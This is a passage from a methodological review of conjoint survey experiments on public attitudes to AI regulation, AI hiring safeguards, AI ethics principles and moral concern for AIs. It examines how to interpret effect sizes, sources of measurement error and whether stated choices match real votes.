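| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.4 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prioritize safety, but the effects in India and China are small and could be due to chance. Both effects become statistically significant without the survey weights. In India, some respondents are weighted 17 times as heavily as the average one because the sample has too few people with little education, which greatly widens the margin of error.

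The safety effect was similar for the workplace, policing and warfare, ranging from 11.8 to 13.7 points. The preference for government authority was close to zero for the workplace and about 3 to 5 points for policing and warfare. Compared with the first set of three tasks, this preference was 4 points stronger in the second set and 3 points stronger in the third. Since it averaged 2.9 points over all three sets, it must have been only about half a point in the first. Respondents may have formed this preference while taking the survey. The safety effect hardly changed from one set to the next.

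### How many people prefer safety?

The first step is to convert the 12.5 points into a share of direct contests between safety and innovation. The software never paired a proposal with an identical one. Each of the eight possible proposals could therefore face seven opponents, four of which had the other purpose. If $s$ is the share of direct contests that safety wins, the AMCE is

$$\frac{4}{7}\left(s - (1-s)\right) = \frac{4}{7}(2s-1).$$

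Setting this equal to 0.125 gives a share of about 61%. By the same calculation, government authority and international rules each won between 52% and 53% of their contests.

Safety could win 61% of contests even if most people preferred innovation, because an intense minority can outweigh a mild majority, as in the medicines example. Suppose everyone strictly prefers one purpose to the other, whatever the rest of the proposal says, and answers without error. Someone who puts safety first chooses it in every contest. Someone who slightly prefers innovation but cares more about who regulates and at what level still chooses safety in 37.5% of contests, like the people who mildly preferred answers about medicines. If $x$ is the share who mildly prefer innovation and everyone else puts safety first, then

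$$(1-x) + 0.375x = 0.61,$$

and $x$ is about 62%. This is an upper bound on the share who prefer innovation, not an estimate of it. At the other extreme, more than 97% could prefer safety.

Random error in people's answers affects this bound. Clayton and colleagues found that people who see the same conjoint task twice within minutes choose the same profile only about 75% of the time. If a fraction $\tau$ of answers are the reverse of the person's true preference, two answers agree with probability $1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$, so 75% agreement implies that $\tau$ is about 0.15. Such errors shrink every AMCE to $1 - 2\tau$, or about 0.7, of its true value. Lundgren and Tallberg did not repeat any tasks, so their respondents' reliability is unknown. If it was typical, the true safety effect is closer to 18 points, and the bound falls.

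| Country | Contests won by safety | Most who could prefer innovation | The same, if 15% of answers are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69% | 49% | 36% |
| Germany | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| United States | 65% | 56% | 47% |
| All seven | 61% | 62% | 55% |

A majority for safety is therefore fairly certain in Britain, Germany and the United States. For the seven countries together, a majority on the other side is mathematically possible, and whether it is plausible depends on the rest of the evidence.

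The average ratings don't show whether most people favored safety over innovation. Safety proposals received about 4.7 out of 7 and innovation proposals about 4.5, a difference of 0.22 points. That difference could arise if nearly everyone rated safety slightly higher, or if 40% of people rated safety a full point higher and 60% rated innovation 0.3 points higher. The similar results for work, policing and warfare don't help much in distinguishing these possibilities, because the same people answered all three sets of questions, and a minority with strong preferences would have affected each set.

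The differences between groups of respondents are more informative. In the extreme case, 62% of people would care more about who regulates and at what level than about the purpose of regulation. Because those two attributes have small average effects, these people would also have to be split almost evenly over them. The group differences show little sign of such a split. Left-wing and right-wing respondents differed only modestly on government authority, and even people who trusted technology companies slightly preferred it. People who favored international cooperation preferred international rules, while those who valued national sovereignty had essentially no preference. The safety effect was larger among respondents who saw AI as a risk, as it would be if a worried minority were driving the average, but Lundgren and Tallberg report that the others also preferred safety, though less strongly.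 It is therefore more likely than not that a majority of the whole sample preferred safety.

Their data could give a more direct answer. In one seventh of the tasks, or roughly 18,300, the two proposals should have differed only in purpose. In those tasks, a mild preference decides the choice as surely as a strong one. In the extreme case described above, safety would win only 38% of them. Random errors would pull the result toward 50%, but not past it unless people with mild preferences made many more errors than others. Lundgren and Tallberg do not report how often safety won these tasks. Researchers could also look for a small group with very strong views on safety by using the method in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022), which sorts respondents into groups with similar preferences and estimates the AMCEs in each group.

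Some studies of AI, such as *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), now warn readers that neither an AMCE nor a marginal mean is a majority preference. Lundgren and Tallberg include no such warning when they write about what citizens prefer.

### Comparing countries and social groups

An earlier experiment on AI policy shows how comparisons between groups can go wrong. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret 2022) surveyed 932 people from opt-in panels in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, India and China in 2019. Each respondent saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms differed in seven attributes, including their effects on jobs, how they handled personal data, whether they discriminated and whether anyone could understand them.

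Several of these attributes had three or more levels, so comparing AMCEs between countries can mislead, as it did for older and younger respondents in the pharmacist example. The choice of reference level can even reverse the apparent disagreement. Suppose people in two countries voted to prohibit the following shares of algorithms with each approach to personal data.

| How the algorithm handles data | Country A | Country B |
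|---|---|---|
| Users choose what it collects | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| It collects data with consent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It collects data without consent | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The two countries treat collection with consent identically, since both prohibit half of the algorithms with this feature. But if the first row is the reference level, the AMCE of collection with consent is +10 points in country A and 0 in country B, so A seems more hostile to it. If the last row is the reference level, the AMCE is −10 points in A and 0 in B, so A seems more tolerant.

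Leeper and colleagues show that the sign, size and statistical significance of such differences can all be arbitrary. They recommend comparing marginal means, and also using a single test of whether two groups differ on any level of an attribute, since its result does not depend on the reference level. Ehret compared AMCEs and found, for example, that collecting data without consent raised the chance of prohibition by 14 points more in Germany than in India. This is evidence that the two samples differed on privacy, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference is due to stricter views of nonconsensual collection in Germany rather than more lenient views of the alternative.

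The seven-country experiment avoids this problem because all its attributes have two levels. The marginal means of two equally common levels add up to 1, so the British AMCE of 22 points implies marginal means of 0.61 for safety and 0.39 for innovation. Changing the reference level reverses the sign of the AMCE in every country but does not change the size of the differences.

Differences in random error can still distort these comparisons. Suppose safety has a true effect of 20 points in one group and 16 in another, but 20% of answers are wrong in the first group and 10% in the second. The estimates will be 12 and 12.8 points, so the effect will wrongly appear larger in the second group. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability varies with personal characteristics and is often lower among younger people and men. When they corrected more than 4,000 subgroup differences from eight conjoint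 studies, about 5% changed sign. They therefore recommend estimating reliability separately for each group.

Error of this kind is unlikely to explain the large gaps between countries. In India, 53% of respondents failed an attention check, compared with 38% in Britain. But even if everyone who failed in India answered at random, the effect of safety among the rest would be only about 6 points, far below the British estimate. Chinese respondents failed less often (31%) and had the strongest preference of any country for government authority, so they were evidently paying attention to the proposals.

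The comparison between elites and other people is less secure. Lundgren and Tallberg defined elites as highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, and compared them with people who had none of these characteristics. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among elites, and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger. Careless answers in one group would have shrunk both effects in that group, so carelessness cannot explain this pattern, but the mix of countries might explain part of it. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes by local standards, compared with about 13% in Germany, Britain and the United States. The elite group therefore probably includes many people from India and China, the two countries where safety had the least effect, and Lundgren and Tallberg report no adjustment for this. Comparing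 elites with other people in the same country would show how much of the gap remains.

### Is regulation misaligned with what people want?

Lundgren and Tallberg added up the effects of the three attributes to judge whole approaches to regulation. The table shows their model's predictions of how often respondents would choose each package over a different one drawn at random.

| Package | All seven countries | United States | China |
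|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, international | 59% | 60% | 54% |
| Safety, government, national | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| Safety, firms, international | 56% | 57% | 43% |
| Safety, firms, national | 53% | 57% | 47% |
| Innovation, government, international | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| Innovation, government, national | 44% | 43% | 57% |
| Innovation, firms, international | 44% | 40% | 42% |
| Innovation, firms, national | 41% | 40% | 46% |

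Lundgren and Tallberg liken the first package to the European Union's AI Act and the last to the current American approach. They conclude that the EU comes closest to what the public wants and that the United States is furthest from it. In their view, China matches public preferences on government authority but departs from them on international cooperation and, to some extent, on safety.

The American result supports the paper's argument. The package the paper associates with US policy tied for last place among American respondents, 20 points behind the most popular one. Nearly all of that gap comes from the purpose of regulation, since Americans only slightly preferred government authority and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

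China's approach looks misaligned with public preferences on international cooperation only when measured against the average of all seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules developed by the government, and cared little whether these rules aimed at safety or innovation.

That average gives each country about the same weight. Weighting by population would give India and China almost four fifths of the total and reduce the safety effect from 12.5 points to about 5, roughly the same as the effect of government authority. The equal-weight average is a reasonable summary of the seven countries, but it doesn't describe what most of their people want.

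The misalignment also looks milder in the ratings. Across the seven countries, the most popular package would receive an average rating of about 4.8 and the least popular about 4.5. Both are above the midpoint of 4, which meant neither support nor opposition. Respondents had to choose between two proposals even when they found both acceptable, so a package can lose most of its comparisons without facing much opposition.

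The respondents also did not judge actual laws. Lundgren and Tallberg decided which package each government's policy resembled, in an unplanned analysis that they describe as exploratory. Real policies often combine government rules with self-regulation, or pursue both safety and innovation, so they could be classified differently, and that could change how closely a government appears to match its public's preferences.

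### What "safety" says about a particular rule

A preference for safety as the purpose of regulation is also compatible with many views about what the rules should be. Someone may value innovation highly but think that companies will pursue it without help, while only regulation will make them prevent harm. She would choose the safety proposals every time but might oppose a rule that greatly slowed innovation. Respondents could not express this because the proposals did not specify what would be given up for safety. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a conference paper on support for regulation in several areas of AI, argues that this support depends on the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government action, as well as on the risks of AI.

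Ehret's experiment was more concrete. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that respondents would prohibit an algorithm. Asterisks again mark effects that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High unemployment risk for people like the respondent | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −7* | −13 |
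| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +8 | +9* |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +2* | +4* |

The Indian figure for unemployment is for a somewhat high risk. The samples averaged fewer than 200 respondents per country, so only the larger differences deserve much attention. In India, 70% of respondents were men, and Ehret had no demographic data for China.

Four countries appear in both experiments, and in both, German and British respondents reacted more strongly to potential harms than Indian and Chinese respondents did. This supports Lundgren and Tallberg's general pattern, although the surveys were six years apart and asked different questions. But Ehret's results also show that reactions depend on the harm. Chinese respondents rewarded an algorithm for creating jobs as much as Germans did, but reacted much less to discrimination. A single effect for "safety" would average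 over these differences.

Ehret also predicted reactions to combinations of features. German respondents were less likely than average to prohibit an algorithm that respected privacy, treated people equally and was easy to understand, even if it threatened jobs and created none. They were more likely than average to prohibit one that lacked all three features, even if it created jobs and threatened none. Such results are closer to what a lawmaker needs, because they show which harms people will accept for which benefits. They still don't show how many algorithms people would prohibit, since respondents had to prohibit one from every pair.

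People can agree on a broad goal but disagree about specific rules. Brookings' *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* reports that an overwhelming majority of Americans want AI to be carefully managed, but finds no agreement on how to regulate the applications in its three case studies.

The same would probably happen with the assistant that refuses questions about medicines. One person might support mandatory refusals because a wrong answer could lead someone to take a dangerous dose. Another might oppose them because someone who cannot reach a pharmacist would get no warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. Both want regulation that strengthens people's safety against AI harms, so they would give the same answers in the seven-country experiment. To find out which rule each person wants, a researcher would have to describe the rules, including whom each one protects and what it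 prevents people from doing.

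## Hiring tools and ethical principles: what respondents read into an attribute

Some employers let an AI system reject job applications before any human reads them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between such systems with different safeguards. Having a human decide mattered to the job seekers about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The right conclusion for an employer depends on what they assumed a human would do differently.

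### Eight choices between hiring systems

The job seekers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each saw eight pairs of systems, said which one she would rather be evaluated by, and rated how acceptable each was on a five-point scale. The systems varied in six attributes:

- who decides (the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants the AI has let through, or a human with suggestions from the AI)
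- the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects (10%, 20% or 30%)
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start
- whether a human will review a rejection on appeal
- whether an independent auditor checks the system for bias

The table gives the AMCEs in percentage points. The last column shows how much each effect changed when the error rate rose from 10% to 30%.

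| Feature | AMCE | Change as errors rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | +28.5 | |
| A human decides (either version) | +27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal to a human | +15.6 | +0.1 |
| Human evaluation from the start | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 |
| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 |

Respondents chose a system in which the AI decided alone only about 23% of the time when the alternative was one in which a human decided. The acceptability ratings put the features in a similar order, so the forced choice did not create these preferences. A majority probably shares the preference for a human, since 77% of respondents chose systems with a human more often than systems without one. That percentage is noisy because each person made only eight choices, but chance would produce most of the variation between respondents even if they all had the same preference.

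### Do applicants want appeals only to correct mistakes?

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether applicants value a procedure for its own sake or for the errors it corrects. If an appeal matters only because it reverses wrongful rejections, applicants should value it more when such rejections are more common. A statistically insignificant change would not rule this out, because a study can miss a real change. They therefore decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 points in either direction as negligible, and tested whether the 90% interval for the change lay entirely within that range. It did for all four safeguards, and for appeals it ran from −2.0 to +2.2 points.

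If respondents valued appeals only for correcting errors, the effect of offering an appeal should have grown with the error rate. Each additional percentage point of wrongful rejections lowered support for a system by about 1.4 points. If respondents thought appeals reversed half of all mistakes, an appeal would save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest, so its effect should have grown from about 7 points to 21. Even if they thought appeals reversed only one mistake in ten, the effect should have grown by nearly 3 points, which is above the top of the interval.

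The size of the effect also suggests that respondents valued appeals for something besides correcting errors. At a 10% error rate, an appeal added 15 points, while eliminating the errors would have added only about 14, if the trend continued below 10%.

But this argument assumes that respondents combined the two rows of the table. Someone who compares features one at a time may rate every system with an appeal higher by the same amount, even if she wants appeals only to correct mistakes. The wording also didn't specify whether the 30% figure for wrongful rejections was before or after appeals. Wang and colleagues add that applicants may doubt that appeals work at a company that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than stated. The result is evidence against the simple explanation that applicants value appeals because they correct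 errors, but it does not show that applicants value them as a matter of respect.

The effect of human involvement did not grow with the error rate either. The effect shrank slightly as the error rate rose, but another standard statistical model showed no clear change, so the researchers drew no conclusion from this.

### Information equivalence

An applicant who takes an appeal as a sign of accuracy is using one attribute to guess another. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the condition that such guesses violate. Let $Z$ be what the survey tells a respondent about the attribute under study, and let $B_i(Z)$ be what respondent $i$ then believes about the background features of the scenario. Two versions of a survey are information equivalent if

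$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0)$$

for every respondent. If "a human decides" makes people expect fewer mistakes, the condition fails, and the effect mixes the value they place on a human decision with a belief about accuracy. Randomization does not prevent this, because it balances what the software shows people but not what they infer from it.

To test how often people make such inferences, Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, then asked about ten other characteristics of the country. Answers to all ten questions differed between the groups. Those told it was a democracy were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. They seemed to be reasoning sensibly from what they knew of real democracies,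 but their reluctance to attack the country could therefore have come from any of these beliefs.

Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Telling them about the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those and closely related points, but seldom eliminated them, and large differences remained in beliefs about religion and wealth. A conjoint experiment is an elaborate version of this second approach and has the same weakness. If respondents trust the table, it controls their beliefs about the features listed there, but few of their other beliefs.

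### When 20 points become 5

Suppose a researcher describes hiring systems without mentioning errors and finds that having a human decide adds 20 points of support. A second group sees the same systems but is also told that each one wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. In this group, having a human decide adds only 5 points.

One explanation is that the first group assumed an AI wrongly rejects 25% of qualified applicants and a human 10%. If each percentage point of errors lowers support by one point, this assumption accounts for 15 of the 20 points.

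The 20 points predict how applicants will react if an employer announces that a human decides but gives no information about errors. The 5 points measure how much applicants want a human when accuracy is the same. An employer whose AI is as accurate as its recruiters could therefore answer most of applicants' objection to AI by publishing convincing evidence of this. But if the recruiters do make fewer mistakes, as applicants assumed, the 20 points are a better measure of what applicants would gain from a human decision.

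The same two figures could also arise without any difference in assumptions about humans and AI. Suppose everyone in the first group assumes a 30% error rate whether a human or an AI decides, and people want a human much more when errors are common. A human decision might then add 20 points at a 30% error rate and 5 points at 10%. Stating the 10% rate would reduce the effect by 15 points, even though nobody had inferred anything from "a human decides".

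To separate these explanations, let $f(h,e)$ be the probability that respondents choose a system with error rate $e$, where $h$ is 1 if a human decides and 0 if the AI does. Let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the error rates that people assume for humans and AI when the table gives none. Stating a common rate $e$ then reduces the effect by

$$\left[f(1,e_1)-f(1,e_0)\right] + \left\{\left[f(1,e_0)-f(0,e_0)\right]-\left[f(1,e)-f(0,e)\right]\right\}.$$

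The first square brackets contain the indirect effect, which works through the belief that humans make fewer mistakes. The braces contain an interaction, which is how much more a human decision matters at the error rate people assume for AI than at the stated one. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* that researchers who compare the two versions of a survey can mistake this sum for the indirect effect.

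Randomizing the stated error rate helps, because the explanations predict different results at 30%.

| Error rate in the table | Effect if people assume humans make fewer errors | Effect if people assume 30% whoever decides |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | +20 | +20 |
| 10% for every system | +5 | +5 |
| 30% for every system | +5 | +20 |

In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) proposed showing the suspected feature to some respondents and withholding it from others. This design shows an attribute's overall effect and its effect with the feature held fixed, but it cannot isolate the indirect effect. Aklin and colleagues add another group that sees the profiles without the feature and guesses its value, which in a hiring study would be each system's error rate. This group doesn't choose between profiles, so the question about beliefs cannot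 affect anyone's choice.

Calculating the indirect effect from these groups requires further assumptions. One is that people who expect humans to make fewer mistakes otherwise have the same preferences as people who don't, once the researcher has accounted for traits such as age and education. Another is that stating the error rate doesn't change anything else about how people think of human decisions.

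Aklin and colleagues tried the method on choices between candidates for mayor. Much of the effect of a candidate's race worked through assumptions about party, which led Democratic respondents to favor nonwhite candidates and Republican respondents to reject them. Most of the effect of political experience did not work through these assumptions. A drop in an attribute's effect after party was added to the table was therefore not a reliable sign that respondents had been guessing the candidate's party.

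### What the hiring experiment controlled

Wang and colleagues randomized each system's error rate and told respondents what it was. Having a human decide added 28.5 points of support at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If respondents believed the stated rates, their preference for a human cannot come from a belief that humans wrongly reject fewer qualified people. Afterwards, 92% correctly recalled that the error rate had varied, so most respondents noticed the figures. They may not have trusted them, however, and the researchers did not ask how accurate they thought each system was.

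Applicants may also expect a human to notice unusual circumstances, or think that a company that pays people to read applications treats its staff better. They may have imagined that an appeal would be quick and free, because the descriptions mentioned no delay or effort. The AMCE for an appeal therefore applies to whatever kind of appeal they had in mind.

Dafoe and colleagues offer the "embedded natural experiment" as another remedy for assumptions about the company. The researcher writes an accident or a lottery into the scenario, so that the feature under study carries no information about anything else. For example, a company might have only enough recruiters to read half of its applications, so it picks that half at random and lets the AI decide the rest. An applicant then learns nothing about the company from hearing that a human will decide her case. The nuclear weapons survey used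 a similar scenario, in which a president either survived an assassination attempt or died and the army took over. This reduced the differences in beliefs more than any other method. In every version of the survey, though, people were less willing to attack a democracy.

Even when Dafoe and colleagues described a company that gave out childcare places by lottery, people told that they had won thought differently of the company than people told that they had lost. Winners may have assumed that there were many places, so a researcher should state the odds. With a hiring lottery, applicants could still think that a human makes fewer mistakes than an AI at the same company, so the researcher would need to state the error rate as well. But a long list of stated details can produce combinations that people find hard to believe.

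### Eleven principles in four countries

Respondents have to supply much more of an attribute's meaning themselves when it is an abstract principle. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a discrete choice experiment on eleven principles taken from a review of 84 published sets of AI ethics guidelines. They recruited 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia through Prolific and 205 in China through Credamo, a similar Chinese service. After exclusions, 829 remained.

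Each respondent imagined a medical diagnosis, a bank loan application or a course taught by AI, and made eleven choices, each between two AI systems. Each system had four of the principles, picked at random. The table shows the estimated weight of each principle, with solidarity as the reference for the overall column.

| Principle | All four countries | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
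| Justice and fairness | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Transparency | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Trust | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Responsibility | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Dignity | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Sustainability | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Solidarity | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

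These weights come from a logit model and are not AMCEs. The difference between two weights determines the odds of a choice. By the study's formula, if the only difference between two systems were that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, respondents would choose the one offering privacy about 56% of the time. If the alternative offered fairness instead, that figure would be only about 51%. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the order from fairness to non-maleficence could easily be due to chance.

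Respondents' priorities differed clearly between uses of AI. Fairness was the top priority for bank loans, and avoiding harm mattered much more for medical care than for the other uses. German respondents were close to the average on every principle, and Americans differed from the average only in caring more about trust. Australians gave more weight than average to privacy and avoiding harm, while Chinese respondents gave less weight to both.

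As with AMCEs, random errors in people's answers shrink these weights. Almost all the weights for China are closer to zero than the overall ones, so random errors may explain part of the gap. But random errors alone would shrink every weight by the same proportion, and the privacy weight shrank much more than the fairness weight. The standard errors for China are about 0.03, so even that difference is uncertain.

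Carroll and colleagues also grouped respondents by their choices. The largest group, 47% of the sample, had almost no preference for any principle except a slight one for responsibility. They call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI. But people who found the principles too vague to compare, or who clicked at random, would produce nearly the same pattern.

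### What "fairness" meant

The study defined each principle with two or three short statements. It described justice and fairness as a system designed to operate fairly, with measures to prevent discrimination and a way to appeal the AI's decisions. Job seekers in the hiring experiment cared more than twice as much about being able to appeal as about a bias audit. A developer who learned only that people want fairness might pay for the audit and leave out the appeal.

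Transparency combined simple explanations with public source code. Trust included being predictable and reliable, which many people would call performance rather than ethics. Non-maleficence meant avoiding all harm, even unintentional harm, which no real medical system can do. The weights reflect these particular definitions, and a less demanding definition of non-maleficence or a more demanding one of sustainability could change the ranking. The "safety" goal in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* was even more open to interpretation.

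Translation is a further difficulty because the German label for non-maleficence means "no harm", while the Chinese one means "without malice". A system without malice can still give a patient the wrong drug. The statements under the label mentioned safety in all three languages, but respondents who relied on the label may have seen less at stake in China than in Germany. This could explain some of the low weight that Chinese respondents gave this principle.

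The labels clearly meant something to many respondents, because the context changed the weights in sensible ways. But the ranking might not hold if the attributes were described concretely. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which was not a conjoint study. They used public data on 1,396 people who said how important it was that an AI's answers be, for example, factual, safe or creative, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models.

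People who gave a quality high priority tended to give higher ratings to answers from models that other participants considered strong on that quality. But they did not favor answers that scored higher on the text measures Chen and colleagues had designed to match it. Specific requests were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave less weight to length in their ratings.

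The text measures may have been poor stand-ins for qualities such as factuality. Even so, a developer who knows that a user values factual answers has to work out which changes to the text will make the answers seem factual to her and which will make them more accurate, since these may be different changes.

A researcher could test Carroll and colleagues' ranking by showing half of the respondents the principles and the other half specific features. For a loan system, the researcher might replace fairness with human review of any refusal within a week, or with equally low error rates for men and women. "Fairness" would be a useful summary if both features kept its rank against equally specific versions of privacy and transparency. If human review ranked first and equal error rates last, the rank of "fairness" would depend on which feature respondents had imagined.

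### How wrong it would be to harm an AI

Even a precisely described attribute can mislead a developer if respondents were asked about something else. In the 2024 CHI conjoint experiment on moral consideration, 1,163 Americans judged which of two AIs it would be more morally wrong to harm. The AIs varied in eleven features, and each participant saw seven of them. The table shows some of the effects.

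| Feature | AMCE |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent, instead of not at all | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent, instead of not at all | +22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions to a great extent, instead of not at all | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent, instead of not at all | +17.6 |
| Has a human-like body, instead of no body | +15.9 |
| Acts autonomously to a great extent, instead of not at all | +10.6 |

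The researchers described behavior, such as expressing emotions, and deliberately did not say whether the AI had feelings. Participants who thought an AI could feel could infer that this one did, while skeptics could respond to the behavior alone. The 22 points for expressing emotions therefore combine a reaction to the behavior with whatever people inferred from it. This design suits a study of how people respond to AIs whose inner lives are unknown, but it does not show how much feelings themselves would matter.

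Participants also judged how people should treat AIs, so the results don't show how an AI should behave. A participant might think it worse to harm an AI that expresses emotions and still not want her own assistant to express any. She might even object to such an assistant because she would feel guilty about switching it off. The researchers warn that if an AI has no moral status, features that attract moral concern could lead people to waste resources on it. Because the choice was forced, the results also include answers from people who saw nothing wrong with harming either AI.

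## Swiss citizenship votes: whether stated choices match real ones

People in a conjoint experiment don't have to live with what they choose. The job seekers might have chosen differently if a company had really been going to use their preferred hiring system to evaluate them. Testing whether stated choices match real ones requires a real decision in which people had the same information as in the survey, and such decisions are rare. The best-known test uses Swiss votes on whether individual immigrants should become citizens.

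### The votes and the survey

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided citizenship applications by secret ballot. Voters first received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin, years in Switzerland, language skills and integration. Applicants with more yes than no votes became citizens.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared these votes with a 2014 survey. They drew 1,979 citizens at random from the voting-age population of the same municipalities and asked them to judge hypothetical applicants described by the same seven attributes. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five formats, which showed one or two applicants at a time, in a table or a paragraph of text. Respondents accepted or rejected each applicant, except in one format where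 they had to choose between two.

Country of origin mattered most in the real votes. Coming from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia, instead of the Netherlands, raised an applicant's rejection rate by about 15 to 19 percentage points. Being highly educated lowered it by about 3 points, while sex, age and years in Switzerland had little or no effect.

The table compares the surveys' estimates of 21 such effects with the effects in the votes. The last column is the correlation between two predictions of how often voters would reject each real applicant, one based on the survey and one on the votes.

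| Survey format | Average difference (points) | Largest difference (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
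| University sample: two applicants in a table, choose one | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

The average differences make the surveys look more accurate than they were. Only about four of the 21 effects were large, so a survey that found no effects would have been off by an average of just 3 or 4 points. The penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants is a harder test. The best format reproduced it almost exactly, but in the format most like the leaflet, where respondents read about one applicant in a paragraph, country of origin had no detectable effect.

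Hainmueller and colleagues think the main reason is attention. Of the respondents who read single paragraphs, 72% accepted all ten applicants, compared with 56% in the best format. Respondents who accept everyone pull every estimated effect toward zero. Respondents who saw two applicants at once also spent about 60% more time on the tasks.

The forced-choice design matters most here because the main experiments on AI use it. It estimated the origin penalty well but overestimated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. A respondent who would accept both applicants still has to reject one, and may use length of residence to break the tie. If so, a forced choice gives weight to considerations that seldom decide a real vote.

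The university sample consisted of students and staff in Zurich, who also made forced choices. They showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but penalized Germans by 10 points and Austrians by 8. Their answers may have been sincere but were a poor guide to how voters in these municipalities had behaved.

None of the surveys predicted the overall rejection rate well. The best format implied a rate of about 21%, when the real rate was 37%. The forced choice came closer only because it makes respondents reject half of all applicants. The surveys did replicate how much each attribute mattered. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a study of Swiss public opinion, overstates this result when it cites the test as showing that conjoint experiments closely replicate the outcomes of popular votes. A similar survey on AI assistants might show that people prefer an assistant that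 says how sure it is, but not how many would accept one that doesn't.

### Why the surveys did so well

Hainmueller and colleagues analyzed only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in these referendums, so the survey task was familiar to them. By contrast, few people have chosen between hiring systems, and nobody has voted on whom a self-driving car should kill.

The researchers also knew what voters had read, so they could copy the attributes from the leaflets in the same order. Someone choosing a real AI assistant, by contrast, may also consider its price, its maker and what their friends use. Because the researchers knew whose votes they were trying to explain, they could sample the right municipalities and weight the respondents to match the voters there.

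Voters also gave up almost nothing by accepting an applicant, no more than survey respondents did, though the real decision could change an immigrant's life. People do give up money or time when they pay for an assistant or wait longer for a human to read a job application. Hainmueller and colleagues note that surveys often predict poorly what people will pay for public goods. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* cites a psychological theory that intentions also predict behavior less well when acting is risky or people have little control over their actions.

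The gap of more than ten years between the last votes and the survey made the test harder, as did respondents' reasons to hide prejudice. The close match is therefore good evidence that a conjoint experiment can identify what drives real decisions, but much weaker evidence that experiments on unfamiliar AI systems do so.

### When people contradict themselves

Respondents also sometimes change their answers when they see the same question again. When Clayton and colleagues repeated eight political science experiments, they showed each respondent the first pair of profiles again after the fifth task, with left and right swapped. On average, 77% of respondents chose the same profile both times, ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across the experiments. None of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

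Ordinary survey questions are more reliable than conjoint choices, which are harder because people must weigh several features at once. In a separate test, Clayton and colleagues asked the same people twice, about a week apart. Answers to direct questions about party and policy matched 87% to 97% of the time, compared with 79.5% for conjoint choices between candidates described by the same features.

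The correction reverses the calculation made for the seven-country experiment. If a share $r$ of repeated answers agree and errors are independent, the probability that an answer is the reverse of what the person prefers is

$$\tau = \frac{1-\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}.$$

Dividing an estimated AMCE by $1-2\tau$ then undoes the shrinkage that such errors cause:

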